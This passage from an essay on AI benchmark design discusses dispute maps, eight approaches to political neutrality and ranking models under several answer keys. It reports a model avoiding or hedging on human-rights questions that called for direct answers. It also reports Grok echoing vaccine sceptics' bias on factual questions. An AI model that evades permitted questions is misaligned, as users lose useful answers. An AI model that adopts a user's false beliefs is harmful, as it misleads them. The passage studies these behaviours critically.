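A benchmark could follow this advice by storing a summary of the dispute with each question. For the Takeshima or Dokdo islands, the summary could contain Japan's and South Korea's claims and the reasons for them. A model would earn credit for matching the summary, whichever country the user lived in.

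AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether such maps change models' scores. A map will omit any community its makers have not heard of, and it can make a factual error look like a reasonable opinion. "People disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" is true, but a parent who hears only that may conclude that the research is evenly divided. The map therefore has to record who holds each position and the evidence for it.

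### Eight approximations to political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible, partly because no point on the political spectrum is neutral. A moderate view is still a political view, and saying nothing can favour whichever side is already stronger. They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and they propose eight ways to do so, which they compare by usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

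| Approach | What happens | What it lacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering directly | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side but labels the bias | Safety, fairness |
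| Uniform neutrality | It answers all users in the same way | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It adopts each user's bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes its general biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

None of the eight has all five qualities. Reflective neutrality is particularly risky on factual questions, as Grok's answers to vaccine sceptics showed.

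Reasonable pluralism seems better suited to disputes about values but, like Overton pluralism, needs someone to decide which views count. Fisher and colleagues note that the philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired the idea, deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. The answer omits any community's view that the evaluator considers unreasonable, so this approach excludes people in much the same way as Wikipedia's rule on reliable sources.

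Fisher and colleagues had to make such a decision in their own experiment. It included 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they wanted a direct answer instead of a balanced one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, mostly departed from this standard, giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions and avoiding another 16.7%. Some communities reject parts of the Declaration, such as equal rights for husbands and wives, and the standard does not require answers to include their view, although many people would agree that human rights do not need a balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective.

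They also propose a "political nutrition label" that would describe a system's biases, with separate versions for different countries and languages. The label would be more informative than a single bias score, but they leave open who should decide what goes on it.

### Scores under several keys

An evaluator can apply the same idea to answer keys by publishing a separate score for each. Suppose three models take a medical test that has an American key and a Japanese key.

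| Model | American key | Japanese key | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| B | 85 | 78 | 81.5 |
| C | 82 | 86 | 84 |

Model A beats model B under both keys, so A ranks higher whether the evaluator picks either key or takes any weighted average of the two.

Ranking models A and C requires choosing one key or deciding how much weight to give each. If the American key has weight *w* and the Japanese key has weight 1 − *w*, model A scores 80 + 10*w* and model C scores 86 − 4*w*. Model A is ahead when *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. The simple average puts model A one point ahead because it gives each key a weight of 50%. A hospital in Osaka would have good reason to ignore that average and choose model C.

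A small lead may also be due to chance if the test has too few questions. Model A is only two points ahead of model B under the Japanese key. On a test of 500 questions, the margin of error for that difference would be about five points if the models' mistakes were independent. The test would need about 3,200 questions to reduce the margin to two points, or fewer if both models tended to miss the same questions.

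Deciding which keys to include in the table is also a choice. Suppose the evaluator adds a third key, under which model A scores 70 and model B scores 88. Model A no longer wins under every key, so these two models also can't be ranked without choosing a key. Adding keys can break a unanimous ranking but never create one. Someone could submit model B's own answers as a key, which would give model B a perfect score, so a table that accepted every possible key couldn't rank any models.

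The evaluator needs a rule for admitting keys and should publish it before testing the models. For example, the rule might require each key to cite a dated, public source and come from a named authority that real users follow. This would admit the Japanese hypertension guideline and exclude model B's answers, but it would also exclude communities that pass on their medical knowledge by word of mouth, unless the evaluator paid someone to record that knowledge with the community's consent.

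The rule would also admit the CDC's rewritten page on autism, because the CDC is a named authority, many people follow it, and the page is public and dated. To exclude the page, the evaluator would have to add that causal claims must agree with the research. People who trust the page may object that this favours the other side. The evaluator can show them the studies from Denmark and Japan, and list the page among the rejected keys with the reason, so they know which evidence they would need to challenge.
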